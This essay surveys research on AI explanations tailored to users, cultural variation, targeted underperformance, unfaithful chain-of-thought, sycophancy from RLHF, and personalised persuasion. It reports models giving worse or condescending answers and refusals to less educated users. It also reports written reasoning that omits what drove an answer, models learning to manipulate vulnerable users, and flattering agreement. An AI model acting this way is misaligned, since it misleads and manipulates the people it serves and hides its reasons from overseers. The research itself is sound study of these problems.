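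Even if the manager's choices matched her principles, her choices might not reveal how she reasons. A weighted sum could predict a clinician's decisions, for example, even if the clinician used a threshold. When Keswani's team interviewed people about allocating kidneys, many described using thresholds. An invented example shows why the difference matters. A hospital administrator offers a kidney only if the transplant is expected to add at least five years to the patient's life. An AI gives two points for each year of life gained and one for each year the patient has waited, and offers a kidney for 13 points or more.

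| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waited | Administrator's threshold | AI's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | Offer | 27: offer |
| B | 8 | 1 | Offer | 17: offer |
| C | 6 | 4 | Offer | 16: offer |
| D | 3 | 2 | Refuse | 8: refuse |
| E | 2 | 5 | Refuse | 9: refuse |
| F | 4 | 7 | Refuse | 15: offer |

The two methods give the same decision for five of the six patients, A to E, so those decisions alone couldn't show which method the administrator used. Patient D doesn't qualify under either method, but would qualify under the AI's after waiting five more years, if the expected benefit stayed the same. Under the administrator's method, D would not qualify however long the wait.

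Someone choosing between two AIs with equally good records therefore has a sensible reason to prefer the one that reasons as they do, because it is more likely to handle an unusual case such as F's in a way they would accept. But they could also find the problem by testing the AI on more unusual cases, which would reveal other kinds of mistake.

### Whether performance should decide

Some researchers think people shouldn't want an AI that reasons as they do. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by J. E. Korteling and others, which argues that trust in AI should depend mainly on its objective performance. Patients seem to partly agree. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a survey in which 3,000 US adults considered hypothetical medical visits that involved AI. The AI's accuracy influenced their choices more than any other feature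 did.

Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria and that many useful systems don't need to reason like their users. But they argue that some people and organisations will refuse to delegate important decisions to an AI whose reasoning is foreign to them, however well it performs. This may be true, but it is a claim about which systems people will use, and people can refuse a system that would have served them better.

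A more basic reply is that performance, like the reliabilists' standard, can only be measured when someone can check the outcome, and no test shows which patient deserved a kidney. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to rank AIs for allocating kidneys and defined accuracy as how well an AI's decisions matched the participant's own, so performance already depended on the participant's judgment.

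Critics also expect an AI that copies human reasoning to be less accurate. Keswani and colleagues reply that it need not be, and that early attempts have not always lost accuracy. The survey can't show how people would respond to a loss of accuracy, because participants chose among equally accurate systems. Someone who wants human reasoning in an AI that allocates ventilators might change their mind on learning that it would save 85 of every 100 patients while the alternative would save 90. Researchers could vary these numbers to find out how much accuracy people would give up.

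*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* mathematically analyses a related trade-off that involves values instead of reasoning processes. It concludes that trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires almost perfect agreement on values. But for a particular task, delegating to an agent with quite different values can be best if the agent is more accurate or can do things the person can't. By this argument, a doctor could reasonably let an AI check prescriptions for dangerous combinations without trusting it to decide when to end life support.

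Stated preferences also can't show whether people would benefit from what they ask for. Clinicians in the melanoma experiments trusted an AI more when its reasons overlapped with their own, but its explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations fitted to a user's own criteria can steer the user's decisions, especially when the explanations are plausible but inaccurate. People often prefer chatbots that agree with them, so they may like familiar reasoning partly because they like agreement. The surveys also mostly recorded the views of the person in charge. A cyclist in front of a self-driving car may not want it to reason like the car's owner, and a patient waiting for a kidney may not want the AI to reason like the hospital's administrator.

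### Similar reasoning and shared mistakes

An AI that reasons differently from its user can catch errors that the user would miss. Suppose a doctor and an AI each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on only 1% of questions and will disagree on 18%, so the doctor knows which cases to check again. If the AI copies the doctor's reasoning perfectly, they will be wrong on the same 10% and never disagree.

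Keswani and colleagues accept that a different approach can help in this way, but note that the evidence is mixed. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Disagreement helps only if the person can work out who is right, which is harder when they can't follow the AI's reasoning.

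Some people want an AI because it differs from them. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants wrote about the qualities of humans and autonomous programs that might allocate scarce care, and they described the programs as unbiased more often than the humans. The participants who asked Keswani and colleagues for an AI that would correct their errors also wanted it to differ from them in at least that respect.

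A doctor could use both approaches. One AI could apply the rules she endorses to routine cases while a separate system reached its own answer by another method. When the two disagreed, she would see the reasons for both answers, with the separate system's reasons given in terms she could check. The first AI would decide as she would on a good day, and the disagreements would warn her about some of the cases in which even her best judgment might not be good enough.

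## Tests of how language models adapt explanations to different users

To explain its reasoning in terms a doctor can check, an AI must be able to adapt an explanation to its reader. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this, mostly by asking them to explain the same thing to several audiences and comparing the results. The models usually change something, but the explanation often doesn't suit the intended reader. They also adapt their explanations when nobody has asked them to.

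### Three ways to make a model adapt

The simplest method is to name the audience in the prompt. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) told models to act as experts and answer "why" questions for people with an elementary, high school or graduate education. They also told the models to leave out greetings and decorative language, because GPT-4 tended to adapt answers to the elementary level by mentioning other kids or playing in the park, which doesn't help explain the subject.

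A system can also store a profile of the user and write that instruction itself. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) describe COMPASS, which explains work plans for teams of robots and people. It stores the user's role, estimates of their attention and understanding, and a count of how often people in that role accepted earlier explanations. It then fills three blanks in a prompt: the level of detail, the tone and the format. For each option, it estimates how likely users are to accept the result:

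estimated acceptance = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

COMPASS estimates the acceptance rate for each format after adding 1 to the number of accepted explanations and 2 to the total, so that a single early response can't push the estimate to 0% or 100%. In a demonstration, AI experts had accepted 29 explanations written as paragraphs and rejected 8, which gave an estimate of 30/39, or about 77%. After more feedback, the counts were 34 accepted and 57 rejected, the estimate fell to 35/93, or about 38%, and COMPASS switched to step-by-step lists. Because it optimizes for acceptance rather than understanding, a version that could also choose which facts to include might learn to leave out unwelcome ones.

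The third method, activation steering, changes the model's internal state. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, its activations, which influence the words that follow. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, adjusted these numbers to suit eleven groups, including biologists, game developers and philosophers. They worked in five steps:

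1. A language model read 500 answers from each group's forum on Stack Exchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites, and listed attributes such as "includes code snippets" and "understands game development".
2. The researchers picked out the attributes most typical of each group, usually five of style and five of knowledge.
3. For each attribute, they ran the model on a sentence that stated it ("You include code snippets") and on one that denied it. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first, which gave a direction linked to the attribute.
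4. They added these directions together, with more weight on the attributes that were more common in the group. The result is the group's steering vector.
5. While the model answered a question, they added this vector to the activations in three neighbouring layers.

The last step has a simple formula:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the steering vector pushes a layer's activations. At 0 the model is unchanged, and at 2 the push is twice as large as at 1. Real layers have thousands of activations, but if a layer had only two, 3 and 1, and the steering vector were 0.5 and −0.2, a λ of 2 would change them to 4 and 0.6.

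Somebody can inspect the text of an instruction or a stored profile, but steering leaves nothing in the conversation. A user who asks why the model gave a particular answer therefore has no record to consult unless the developer provides one.

### Whether explanations suit their readers

Joshi and colleagues showed people GPT-4's explanations for 400 questions, without saying who each was for, and asked which level of education each explanation suited. The readers chose the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They thought most of the explanations were for people with a high school education. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also found explanations on the web, and readers chose the intended level for these 79% of the time. Some of that gap may come from style, since the researchers took elementary explanations from a forum for simple answers and graduate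 ones from research papers, which are easy to recognise.

GPT-4 gave educated readers longer answers with rarer words. It also more often told them how something happens (a plant sheds pollen because the tips of its anthers dry out) instead of what it is for (a plant sheds pollen in order to reproduce). Explanations of how something happens rose from 55% at the elementary level to 64% at the graduate level, so the reasons changed a little along with the wording. But the elementary explanations averaged 54 on a common readability scale where higher scores mean easier text. That score usually indicates text for the last years of high school.

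In a second experiment, people at each level of education judged whether an explanation told them something new and connected it to something they already knew. Physics graduates found such an explanation at their own level for only 19% of questions. The explanations from the web did better with every group. Joshi and colleagues point out that people with the same education know different things.

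The GPT-4 version they tested dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable. Vázquez and colleagues used the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain a construction plan and a farming plan to AI experts, experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. Five people with a computer science background then guessed the intended reader of each of 72 explanations. They were right 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for farming. This was difficult because the researchers combined every type of reader with every tone, format and level of detail, so some explanations for non-experts were formal and long. The raters recognised the explanations for non-experts least often, at 37% and 23%.

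Vázquez and colleagues also let 32 people choose the detail, tone and format they wanted, and compared their ratings of the explanation before and after the change. For the construction plan, 40 of the 96 ratings rose, 30 fell and 26 stayed the same. Among the four experts in finance and management, 7 of 12 ratings fell. Most participants said the new explanation improved their understanding, but a second explanation might have done that even without the requested changes.

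Fichtel and colleagues found that stronger tailoring can have drawbacks. They compared a prompt that only named the group, their own steering method, and an earlier method by Kai Konen and colleagues that steers the model using average activations from whole answers by the group. Automatic tests on 97 science questions estimated how specific each explanation was to its group and what share of its statements Wikipedia supported. Three biologists, three game developers and three philosophers also rated explanations written for their own group on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

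| Method | Specific to the group (0–1) | Facts supported (0–1) | Experts: fits my group | Experts: plausible | Experts: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the group | 0.13 | 0.32 | 3.12 | 4.56 | 4.03 |
| New steering method, with attributes also in the prompt | 0.44 | 0.23 | 4.17 | 3.87 | 3.64 |
| Earlier steering method | 0.69 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 2.75 | 2.70 |

As explanations became more specific to the group, the share of supported facts fell. The test may account for some of this drop, since a fair comparison between genes and computer code would count as unsupported if it isn't in Wikipedia. But the experts also found the steered explanations less plausible.

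The answers to "How does DNA work?" illustrate the problem. When the prompt only named game developers as the audience, the model explained base pairs and proteins and added a line about using genetics in games. The earlier steering method produced program code. The new method compared DNA to a game's code and genes to its functions, then drifted into the benefits of commenting one's code. It never mentioned bases or proteins, so a game developer would have learned very little about DNA.

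The experts gave the plain prompt the highest average rating for helpfulness, but they often disagreed with one another, and the methods did not differ significantly on the science questions. A game developer who asks about DNA is a beginner in biology, and may want a clear explanation of the biology more than a reference to their job. Fichtel and colleagues warn that group profiles can become stereotypes. They asked the experts whether the explanations were helpful but didn't test what anyone had learned, so the ratings can't establish whether a well-chosen analogy would have taught the experts more.

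### Answers that change with language and country

Models may also change their reasoning style when only the user's language changes. In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE in English and Chinese. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), both models gave more holistic answers in Chinese and more analytic ones in English, the same contrast psychologists have reported between Chinese and American participants. The tasks included judging whether personality or circumstances caused someone's behaviour (MIT Sloan, *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*). The models' advice also changed with the language. When asked to choose an insurance slogan, GPT tended to pick one about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future"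 in English.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the result. They ran similar tasks on eight models and found that language had only scattered effects and that no model showed a consistent tendency across tasks.

| | Lu, Song and Zhang | Sun and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 | 8, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE |
| Questions per task | 4–12, by Sun and Wang's count | 30–60 in the main experiments |
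| Repetition | 100 answers per measure in each language | Randomness set to the minimum |
| Source of the questions | Established psychological measures | New questions adapted from the same measures |
| Reasons | Not required | Required for every answer |
| Result | More holistic in Chinese | Few effects, which varied by model and task |

Asking the same four questions 100 times gives a precise estimate for those four, but little evidence of how a model would answer a fifth. Sun and Wang's larger set of questions gives better evidence of that. But they had to write new questions because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, so a difference between the two sets could explain part of the disagreement. Requiring reasons might also have changed the answers, as it did for the shoppers who had to justify their choice of product.

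One of Sun and Wang's experiments is a particularly weak test because it asked models, in both languages, to explain people's behaviour as "an average Chinese person" would. Lu and colleagues had found that telling a model to play a Chinese person made its English answers resemble its Chinese ones, so they would also expect language to matter little here. The experiment on formal logic is harder to dismiss, since none of the eight models showed an effect of language. Together, the two papers suggest that language can change a model's answers to particular questions, but not that each language brings out a stable style of reasoning.

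If such changes occur, they depend on the language used rather than the individual user. Zhang gives the example of English speakers in Singapore and Malaysia, who may receive advice shaped by American norms.

Models also respond to the country where a situation takes place. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave six models social dilemmas in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a guest in India may have to choose between waiting for the host and eating while the food is hot. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for people's age and 0.7% for their gender. Models allowed the personal preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and favoured custom more often in much of Asia and the Middle East.

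Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed personal preferences most often, while Mistral nearly always chose the custom, even when host and guest both preferred to ignore it. A user may take such advice as fact about India, but it may reflect the model more than the country.

Borah and colleagues compared the models with 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. People agreed least about situations in their own country. The models often chose the majority's answer but were poor at recognising which situations divided people. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24. Telling the models to answer as someone of a given country, age and gender brought some closer to the human answers and moved others further away. Any single answer would also have hidden people's disagreement, which is useful information for, say, a guest deciding whether to start eating.

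### Worse answers for some users

A model that detects a user's education might simplify its wording, but it might also give a worse answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the models' answers with those they gave without a biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

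On questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. The differences were smaller on the science questions, where GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. The largest drop overall was for non-native speakers with little education.

Claude also refused to answer these people almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the terminology seemed outside the user's experience in a small village. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in about 44% of those given to less educated users. On some topics, such as nuclear power and anatomy, Claude refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia but answered the same questions for other users.

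Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers train models on people's ratings, and raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm their mistakes. The researchers admit that their biographies were caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. They published a revised version of the paper in March 2026 with the same conclusions, but the models it covers are now old.

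The effect can also reverse, so models aren't always less accurate for the same groups. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested whether irrelevant personal details changed models' predictions of a drug's side effects. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, was less accurate for people with postgraduate degrees or private insurance, and more accurate for those with less education or unstable housing.

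*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) calls the effect of these biographies a penalty for an explicit identity. Most users reveal their background less directly, through how they write. In September 2026, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens reported a test of this in *Lost in Translation*, using 34 models whose weights anyone can download. They took real requests in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate each into several English versions of varying fluency. They scored these versions from 1 to 4 on features such as organisation, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation).

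The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but when a request was poorly organised or had a limited vocabulary, their replies tended to be weaker in the same way. Each extra point on a feature of the request was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the answer, on a five-point scale. At 0.14 per point, the three-point difference between the lowest and highest request scores would add 0.42 points, twice the 0.21 points associated with a model ten times as large.

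Not all of this is unfair treatment, because a request that scores 1 for content is vague or off-topic, and even a careful human assistant would answer it less well. Spelling and punctuation, which had one of the larger effects, are better evidence of unfair treatment because a misspelt request usually contains the same information. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to score the answers. Its scores correlated with those of two human raters at 0.55, so they only partly reflected the raters' judgments.

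Whether a model should match a user's simple vocabulary depends on what the user needs. Short, common words may help someone who asks how a vaccine works. But a user who asks for a job application letter may be using the model because they can't write one in fluent English, and they could be rejected if the letter matches their own vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues measured only the first reply, so their results don't show whether such users eventually get a good letter, or how much longer it takes them.

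### Two explanations of one computation

Even when a tailored explanation suits its reader, it may be false. Vázquez and colleagues' construction example includes a plumbing task that either a robot or a human worker can do:

| | Cost | Chance of success per attempt | Retries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 5 | 95% | 2 |
| Worker | 10 | 98% | 1 |

Suppose the planning program gives the job to the robot, and a language model explains why. It might tell a finance manager that the robot is cheaper but less reliable, and tell an engineer that the program chose the robot because it is more reliable. Each explanation addresses what its reader cares about, but the first is false. If attempts are independent, the robot is more likely to finish the job, because it fails all three of its attempts in 1 in 8,000 cases (0.05³), while the worker fails both attempts in 1 in 2,500 (0.02²). The second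 explanation is correct about reliability but could still misrepresent why the program chose the robot, for instance if the program had chosen on cost alone.

An engineer could check both explanations against the planning program's inputs and rules. COMPASS makes this easier by giving the language model the actual plan and the data behind it, so explanations for different readers can draw on the same record. When a language model explains its own answer, there is usually no such record. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added two numbers, and it could presumably have given the same account in simple words for a child or in technical ones for a mathematician.

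In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, but it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

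A user's profile could work like a hint. Claude 3 Opus sometimes gave the user's background as its reason for refusing, but a model might give a less accurate answer because of the user's background and never mention it. Researchers could test this by changing only the profile, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the profile.

Another 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a sensible-looking argument for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model usually failed to mention the hints, so a model can be consistent and still leave out what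 influenced it.

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain film recommendations that came from a separate program. The program finds a path from a film the user has watched to a new one, such as from *Interstellar* to *Dark Water* because both count as dramas. The researchers requested 18 versions of each explanation, some for a lay user and some for a user who understood recommendation programs. They gave the language model the path for only seven versions. For five of the other 11, they told it to make the program more transparent without telling it how the program had reached its choice.

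A model that writes an explanation without the path might tell a lay user that *Dark Water* suits their taste for suspense, and tell a technical user that people with similar histories enjoyed it. Both explanations would sound reasonable, but neither would describe the link through drama. Wardatzky and colleagues found that neither people nor language models reliably noticed when an explanation was not factual.

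Developers increasingly use language models to rate explanations because it is much cheaper than recruiting people. The 14 models in this study ranked explanations somewhat as 216 human participants did, but their scores agreed poorly with the participants' scores. Better agreement would only help predict what people say about an explanation. To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers would have to give readers a task that uses it, such as judging whether the program might still have suggested *Dark Water* if the user had watched a different drama instead of *Interstellar*. Readers could work out that it might if they knew about the link through drama, but not if they had heard only about a taste for suspense.

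## Experiments on flattery and personalised persuasion

Developers use people's ratings both to judge explanations and to train language models. If raters reward answers that agree with them, training can teach a model to agree. Researchers have tested whether models agree more when they have information about the user, and how this agreement affects users.

### How training on approval produces agreement

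The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second program, called the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and scores new answers accordingly.
3. Training adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

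Suppose raters compare an answer that endorses a user's mistaken belief with one that corrects it, and 55% choose the endorsement. Some may share the mistake, and others may find the correction rude. Reward models usually convert such choices into scores like this:

difference in score = ln(share choosing the endorsement / share choosing the correction)

Here the difference is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. This is small, but the third step can magnify it. In a common form of this training, a fully trained assistant follows this rule:

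odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(difference in score / β)

The number β (beta) sets how strongly training holds the assistant to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, a slight preference among raters for agreement can raise the assistant's odds of agreeing from 1 to e², or about 7.4. An assistant that agreed half the time before training would then agree about 88% of the time.

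In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants were sycophantic across a range of writing tasks. They also found that people's recorded preferences tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. This summary of their results comes from *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026).

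In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer who tested such a model on typical users could easily miss the problem.

Later work has tried to explain the process more exactly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often couldn't tell whether the reward model, the training algorithm or both together made sycophancy worse. It analyses how training amplifies a bias in the original comparisons. *Semantic Reward Collapse* suggests another cause. Raters may mark an answer down because it is false or because it is unpleasant to hear, and training may combine both complaints in a single score. If so, collecting more ratings of the same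 kind wouldn't solve the problem.

Training a model to sound friendly can also change some of its conclusions, even when the developer wants to change only the wording. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared ordinary models with versions trained to be warmer. Each model answered the same questions with and without a mistaken remark from the user, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions that a model got wrong both times counted as ordinary errors, to isolate the answers that changed because of the remark. The warm versions could be less accurate and more sycophantic.

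Sycophantic models may still be able to give the right answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used instructions to create four versions of an assistant, from objective to strongly sycophantic. All four were about equally accurate on general knowledge, but the more sycophantic versions were less accurate under pressure during a conversation. The objective version validated users about 50% of the time, and both sycophantic versions did so about 94% of the time. The stronger instruction mainly made the assistant accept users' assumptions more readily, which an evaluator would have missed by counting only validating remarks.

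### Advice from a model that knows its user

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether having information about a user leads a model to sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for anything they would normally ask one. They sent an average of 90 messages each, about subjects such as coursework, budgeting and health.

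The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong. In all ten, readers had blamed the person who posted. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversations, and with a "memory profile", a summary of the student drawn from those conversations. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

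| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three models, the profiles had a larger effect than the conversations they summarised, although a summary can't contain more about a student than its source. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise and the conversations did not. Two other results suggest that knowledge of the user was not the main cause. A better understanding of a student's personality did not significantly increase agreement in the two models where the researchers measured it. In three models, agreement rose by 5 to 15 points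 when the background consisted of artificial conversations unrelated to the student.

So these models may have become more agreeable partly because an instruction to personalise works like an instruction to agree, and partly because any long conversation changes how they answer. Developers can do something about both. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so background about a user doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic.

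Knowing the user mattered more for political explanations. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, from 1 to 4. On average, giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it couldn't infer their politics at all.

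This mirroring is less clearly a fault. There is no single correct policy to explain, and a model that picks one the student likes may describe it accurately. The harm would come if a student asked about ten subjects and kept hearing about policies they already supported. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive requires a value judgment.

The study was small, and all five models are now old. The researchers couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, so they built their own memory profiles. In the conflicts, "wrong" meant judged wrong by a Reddit forum.

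Researchers can also describe the same moral conflict from each side and check whether the model supports whoever is asking, which doesn't require anyone to decide who was right. *When the market asks no price* cites a benchmark called ELEPHANT, on which language models affirmed both sides in 48% of cases. A model that does this has matched its conclusion to the user, since two people can't both be right that the other is entirely to blame.

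### How agreement affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models side with users and how this affects people. In one example, a Reddit poster had looked for a bin in a park, found none and left their rubbish hanging on a tree branch. Other people on the forum replied that visitors to parks without bins should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

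The paper, published in *Science*, reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The gap is about 49 percentage points, not 49%, and seems to be the average of gaps of 48, 51 and 47 points on three sets of questions. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, while the models averaged about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder, a news site, also reports the gap in percentage points.

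Most replies to these requests took no clear position, and the main figures exclude them. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also calculated explicit endorsements as a share of all replies. By that measure, nine of the 11 models still endorsed users more often than people did. Models also differed greatly on harmful or dishonest actions. When they took a clear position, Qwen endorsed about 22% of these actions and DeepSeek about 71%.

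To study the effects on people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. In one conflict, a man told relatives at his brother's house that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. Participants read a reply that either defended him or said he should have waited. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them.

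Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were among people who had received the supportive reply.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the tone also varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
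| Imagined conflict, with the stated author also varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about what had happened. But participants who received a supportive reply rated it higher, and in the experiments with the largest and smallest effects they were about 13% more inclined to use the same AI again.

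These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery. They didn't include a neutral reply, so criticism may have lowered one group's belief that they were in the right as much as support raised the other's. In the third experiment, the researchers deliberately asked participants about ambiguous conflicts, and instructed the opposing chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified whatever they had done. Some people who became more willing to apologise may therefore have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but not that disagreement gave them a more accurate view of what had happened.

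The experiments with imagined conflicts are more informative about adaptation. Researchers wrote some replies in a warm, casual tone and others in a neutral one, but tone made no significant difference to how participants judged the conflict. The reply's verdict and the arguments for it did affect their judgment. Supportive replies were also less likely to consider the other person's point of view, so participants heard different reasons as well as a different conclusion. Together with the research on warm models, this suggests that a friendly tone alone does little harm to the reader's judgment, but that a developer who trains a model to be friendly should check whether its answers have changed.

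Labelling the reply as AI-written didn't protect participants either. They trusted it less, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Those who considered its author more objective were influenced more. An AI that uses the careful reasoning a user prefers to support a flattering verdict might therefore do more harm than one that gives gushing praise, although Cheng and colleagues didn't test this.

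### Which chatbot people choose

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment on which chatbot people choose after trying the alternatives, which ratings of a single reply can't show. In the experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then selected the one they would most want to go on talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

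People who chose the kinder chatbot were more likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice the most objective. So people may know what kind of help they are choosing, and someone who wants company after a bad day isn't making a mistake by picking the kinder chatbot. But a developer who sees only the choice can't tell whether the person wanted comfort or a second opinion.

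Such choices would be better evidence if they had consequences. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, knowing that the choice would take effect for a randomly selected 1% of them.

People may also enjoy one thing about an agreeable chatbot and be persuaded by another. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments on political attitudes by Steve Rathje and colleagues. In the third, 1,183 people talked to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Some chatbots provided facts, while others only validated or disagreed. The researchers found that one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that never compliments users could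 therefore still entrench their views by selecting evidence in their favour.

### Persuasion with personal data

Persuasion experiments fix the conclusion in advance, so they can show how much more persuasive a system becomes when it fits the rest of its message to the listener.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people without such details. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of reaching a given level of agreement to about 64%.

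Without the personal details, GPT-4's advantage over people was 21.3%, which was not statistically significant. Human debaters gained no measurable advantage from the details. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, with 900 participants, reported almost the same advantage for personalised GPT-4.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found a much smaller effect. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK took part, and most of them talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation:

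- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information along with details such as age, education and party.
- They used a second model, trained on the same kinds of information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

Personalisation moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. A typical conversation moved opinions by about 9 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

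The two results conflict less than they seem to because they use different comparisons. Salvi's headline figure of 81.7% compares a personalised AI with a human debater, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has without personal details. Hackenburg's figure compares AI conversations with and without personalisation. A similar comparison from Salvi's figures gives about 50% higher odds with personal details (1.817 / 1.213 ≈ 1.5), but this estimate is imprecise because there were only 150 debates in each condition. Even the 81.7% figure has a plausible range of 26% to 161%.

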